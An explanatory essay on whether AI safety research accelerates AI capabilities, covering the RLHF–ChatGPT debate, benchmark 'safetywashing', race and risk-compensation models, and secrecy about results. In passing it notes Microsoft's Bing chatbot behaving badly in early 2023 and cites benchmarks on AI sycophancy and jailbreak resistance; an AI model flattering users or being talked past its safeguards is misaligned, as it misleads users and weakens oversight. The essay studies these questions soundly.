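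In the discussion under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, a critic attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. The critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT, by starting a contest between Google and Microsoft, advanced AI capabilities about as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked about as well. The critic offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a counterexample. It behaved so badly in early 2023 that it hardly seemed fit to sell, and an outsider had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF.

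They also disagreed about whether someone else would have done the work. Christiano believed that John Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. The critic replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the method if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercial AI. A team with no ties to Christiano doing the same work would be better evidence. DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT came out, but DeepMind researchers had co-written the original 2017 paper with Christiano, so they were not independent either.

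Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the size of the effect than it first seemed. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI one to four weeks closer. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because much of the new money would go straight into building AGI. The critic also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which implies that RLHF brought AGI at least four to eight weeks closer. Christiano's "wild" guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI a few days closer.

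This case comes from inside a lab, so it is limited evidence about people who build nothing. A university researcher could have published the same idea, but Christiano had OpenAI's models and engineers to make it work.

### Looking inside models

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model produces its answers. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Later that year a team mostly at Stanford used this finding to test possible replacements for the transformer. These were bad at this sort of recall, so the team designed one, called H3, that did it better.

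Here a discovery about how models work clearly helped people design another model. The benefit to the labs was probably modest, since transformers remained the standard design and the Stanford team might have noticed the weakness without Anthropic's research. Anthropic also builds models, so this is another case of safety research that began inside a lab.

### Tests that become targets

Groups that build nothing have a more obvious influence through the tests they write. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safetywashing* that a benchmark, or standard test, provides information about what models can do, which can guide policy, and also sets up a competition for the best score.

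OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI disclosed this only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was paying. OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, though it had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch AI kept some back as a check. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open.

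Even a lab that never trains on such a test can use it to see which of its experiments are working. OpenAI evidently thought this was worth paying for. But OpenAI could have hired mathematicians itself, so Epoch AI's involvement may have added more to the score's credibility than to the model's abilities.

METR's best-known measure is the "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. OpenAI's 2025 safety report on GPT-5 included METR's estimate for that model. A rising time horizon is good publicity for a company that sells AI workers, and people who want to slow AI down cite the same figures as a warning.

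Published scores also show each lab how close its rivals are. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models countries racing to use a dangerous military technology. It finds that such information can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the countries turn out to be close together or far apart. An evaluator could therefore make the race more or less dangerous without helping anyone build anything.

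### When safety scores follow capability

Ren and colleagues wanted to know whether safety tests measure anything besides general ability. They gathered results for 27 base models, which have only learned to continue a text, and 26 chat models. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a capability score, weighting the tests so that the score captured as much of the difference between models as possible. The score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results on these tests.

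They then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on more than 20 safety measures. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. These are some of the results for chat models. A higher score always means a safer model.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 0.89 |
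| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike when making decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
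| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the first four rows look like more capability tests. About half of the safety tests were closely correlated with capability. A lab can raise its scores on those tests by training a bigger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". Google DeepMind, for example, had reported results on a version of the bias test BBQ that had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. The test's designers had included that version only for comparison.

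None of this shows that safety research makes models more capable. If a score rises by itself as models grow, the people working to raise it may be wasting their time without helping any builder. Ren and colleagues make a stronger charge against scalable oversight, the area of safety research that studies how people can supervise AIs that know more than they do. They say that many of its methods were really ways to improve general capability. Its researchers often judged those methods by accuracy on GPQA and QuALITY. GPQA's designers had hoped it would help with oversight, but it has since become a standard measure of how much models know.

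Later studies found no single relationship between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested how readily models would misuse dangerous abilities, and reported a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and how highly users rated the models. This broadly fits the table, where tests of what a model knows or understands mostly track capability and tests of how it tends to behave don't. (WMDP is an exception only because it counts knowledge against the model.)

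Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 17 capability tests and 39 safety tests. Safety tests that claimed to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently, so it makes little sense to ask how "safety" in general relates to capability. They also found that accuracy on the bias test BBQ, often the only bias result companies report for a new model, behaved more like a measure of reasoning than of bias.

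A correlation can also depend on how researchers score a test and which models they include. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one test, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. The correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71 when the score covered both safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when it covered only safe ones. The safe-only correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models. Ren and colleagues used a larger sample of 26 chat models, but some of their figures might also change with more models.

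### People, money and respectability

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the safety organisation FAR AI, reports on interviews with 17 experts in the field, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked each of them what big mistakes the field had made. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, and three thought safety researchers were too close to these companies. Daniel Filan said that if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people very worried about climate change, "you might think that something was going wrong".

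The other 12 didn't necessarily disagree with the five, because not every topic came up in every interview. The interviewer also sought a variety of opinions, and nobody from MIRI was available. The interviews therefore show that this worry is common among experts, but not how common it is or whether it is correct.

Jamie Bernardi, one of the interviewees, thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm because ChatGPT made policymakers take notice of AI. Publicity about the power of a future technology can attract both regulators and investors, and it is hard to reach only one of these groups.

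Safety research may speed up labs more through its staff than through its publications. Christiano thought the best argument that people like him had done harm was that they had helped to train language models at all, not that they had developed RLHF. If that argument is right, a theory institute that publishes nothing useful to labs could still speed them up by training people they later hire.

Labs can also benefit from the field's good reputation by labeling capabilities work as safety research. Ren and colleagues observe that people tend to accept work by safety teams or famous safety researchers as safety research, even when the same work by others would look like ordinary capabilities research. Researchers who want grants also have a reason to use the label.

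### Safer, or only faster?

When research makes AI safer, labs may respond by taking more risks, much as a driver with better brakes may go faster. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that RLHF had this effect, because making models more reliable may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable ones.

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for exploring when safety breakthroughs would lead to safer AI. In a related model from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), developers divide their spending between safety and performance. A number called θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 0.5, a 1% rise in performance reduces safety by about 0.5% unless the developer spends more on safety. A large θ means a large "safety tax", and there is no tax if θ is zero or negative.

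A simpler example shows how research that makes safety easier to achieve could fail to make anyone safer. Two labs each decide how powerful a system to build. A lab's chance of winning is its share of the two systems' combined power, and each unit of its system's power adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster if it wins. A lab scores 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 otherwise.

Each lab does best with about 33 units when the other chooses the same. It then has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 67% chance of avoiding disaster, so its expected payoff is about 0.33. Dropping to 20 units would make it safer but less likely to win, and rising to 50 would do the opposite. Either change would reduce its payoff to 0.30.

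Safety researchers now halve the danger, so each unit of power adds only half a percentage point to the chance of disaster. Both labs respond by doubling the power of their systems to about 67 units, and the chance is 33% again. But if nobody yet knows how to build a system of more than 40 units, the labs have to stop there, and the chance falls to 20%.

This example relies on two convenient assumptions: that the research works equally well at every level of power and that the chance of winning follows one exact formula. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes an edge case that needs assumptions of this kind, and the tool's developers consider that case highly unlikely in practice. They expect labs to offset less of a safety improvement when those labs are already building nearly the most powerful systems they can. Research that also helped labs build more powerful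 systems would weaken this protection.

For the takeoff described earlier, Gan calculates that making safety work 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to the same speed. But the labs would respond by increasing the share of their computing power that goes into research from 50% to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26% to 34% of the benefit.

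Making safety work less productive doesn't slow the labs in Gan's model either. When safety work is a quarter less productive, the labs put 95% of their computing power into research and the chance of catastrophe rises to 89%, because going slower no longer adds enough safety to justify falling behind. If this is right, safety researchers couldn't make the race safer just by stopping work.

Research that makes safety cheaper also leaves a lab with more to spend. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk once AGI arrives. Safety research could therefore bring AGI sooner without making it more dangerous, though critics of safety research often treat speed and danger as one question. These are all models of how labs might behave, and nobody has checked their predictions against what real labs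 do after a safety breakthrough.

### What to publish

Some researchers keep ideas to themselves to avoid helping the builders, as MIRI did with most of its new results from 2018 on. Byrnes, in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, describes refusing to tell other safety researchers how he thinks future AGI will work. His ideas are useful only if they are right, and in that case they might bring AGI closer.

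Byrnes would wait to share a fact that is essential for building AGI, even if it would also help a colleague invent a safety technique. If the fact is correct, somebody working on capabilities will publish it sooner or later, and his colleague can start on the technique then. There is plenty of other safety work to do in the meantime. If DeepMind discovers the fact first and keeps it secret, its own safety team can develop the technique, and the company can take more time because its rivals don't know the fact.

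Defenders of RLHF draw the opposite conclusion from the same premise. They argue that developing the method early did little harm because somebody would have found it anyway. The premise alone supports neither side, because publishing an idea two years before other people would find it gives both the builders and the safety researchers two extra years to use it. What matters is who would gain more from those years. Byrnes is thinking of facts that safety researchers can do without for a while, whereas Christiano thought the harder parts of his research had to wait for RLHF, so delaying it would have done more harm.

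A commenter objected that nobody can solve an engineering problem without being free to talk about it. Another agreed with Byrnes about the present, but thought that alignment research needs some capabilities progress to test its ideas. This commenter wrote that alignment research would eventually have stalled if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for 50 years.

Secrecy can also make the research worse. Ajeya Cotra, another of FAR AI's interviewees, thought MIRI and some others had been too secretive. Researchers who share nothing get little criticism from people who see the problem differently. She also took secrecy as a sign that results weren't very good, since people with impressive results are more tempted to share them. That seems a little unfair to anyone who believes their results are dangerous, but outsiders can't tell whether researchers are withholding results because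 they're dangerous or because they're weak.

Byrnes himself gives a good reason to publish safety ideas early, as long as they don't reveal how to build AGI. New concepts can take years to develop and more years to win acceptance, and an early warning can influence which kind of AI people try to build. Changing direction would be much harder once one approach was close to succeeding.

Some safety research contains little that a lab could use to get ahead, such as studies of how inspectors could detect a secret training run or how to build an off switch for a data centre. The same is true of most tests for dangerous knowledge. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models did worse on the weapons tests, so a lab can't improve those scores just by training a bigger model.

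### Why nobody knows how many weeks

To find out how much a piece of research sped up AGI, we would have to compare the date AGI arrives with the date it would have arrived without the research. We can estimate the difference roughly by multiplying how much later somebody else would have done the work by the share of progress in the meantime that depended on it. If other people would have developed RLHF six months later, and 5% of progress during those months depended on it, developing it early brought AGI about nine days closer.

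The result depends heavily on these guesses. A delay of three months and a share of 2% give about two days, while a delay of two years and a share of 20% give nearly five months. Reasonable people could defend either pair for RLHF, because labs rarely publish how much each method adds to their revenue or research, and many of the people who might have discovered RLHF independently knew those who did.

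Christiano first objected to the $10 billion estimate because ChatGPT was one of many causes. He argued that if the transformer, GPT-3 and Google's early caution each got that much credit, the total would far exceed the change being explained. He later noted in the critic's defence that independent causes don't simply add up, because some raise investment while others lower it. A hundred such causes worth $10 billion each would typically change total investment by about $100 billion, rather than $1,000 billion, because the squares of their effects add up.

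Christiano argues more generally that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI, and most of them aren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution should be a small part of the total. This is a sensible starting point, but one unusually important method can contribute far more than the average. The rough calculation also leaves out effects that are hard to express in weeks. The critic worried most that ChatGPT had drawn in Google and Microsoft, which might be less careful than the smaller labs and might make AI harder to regulate.

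Like Amodei, Christiano thinks time lost early on matters less than time lost later, when researchers will have systems that are close to being dangerous. He adds that few people were doing anything to reduce the risk in 2018. He also thinks slow progress early on can lead to a sudden jump later, because companies spending $1 billion on a training run have more room to scale up quickly than companies already spending $10 billion.

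Relying on this would require predicting which shortage will hold AI back, and Byrnes doubts that anyone can do that well enough. He argues that bringing the final stage forward by some number of years is like having every alignment researcher hibernate for that long. They could still work during the final stage after waking up, but they would have lost the work they could have done in those years.
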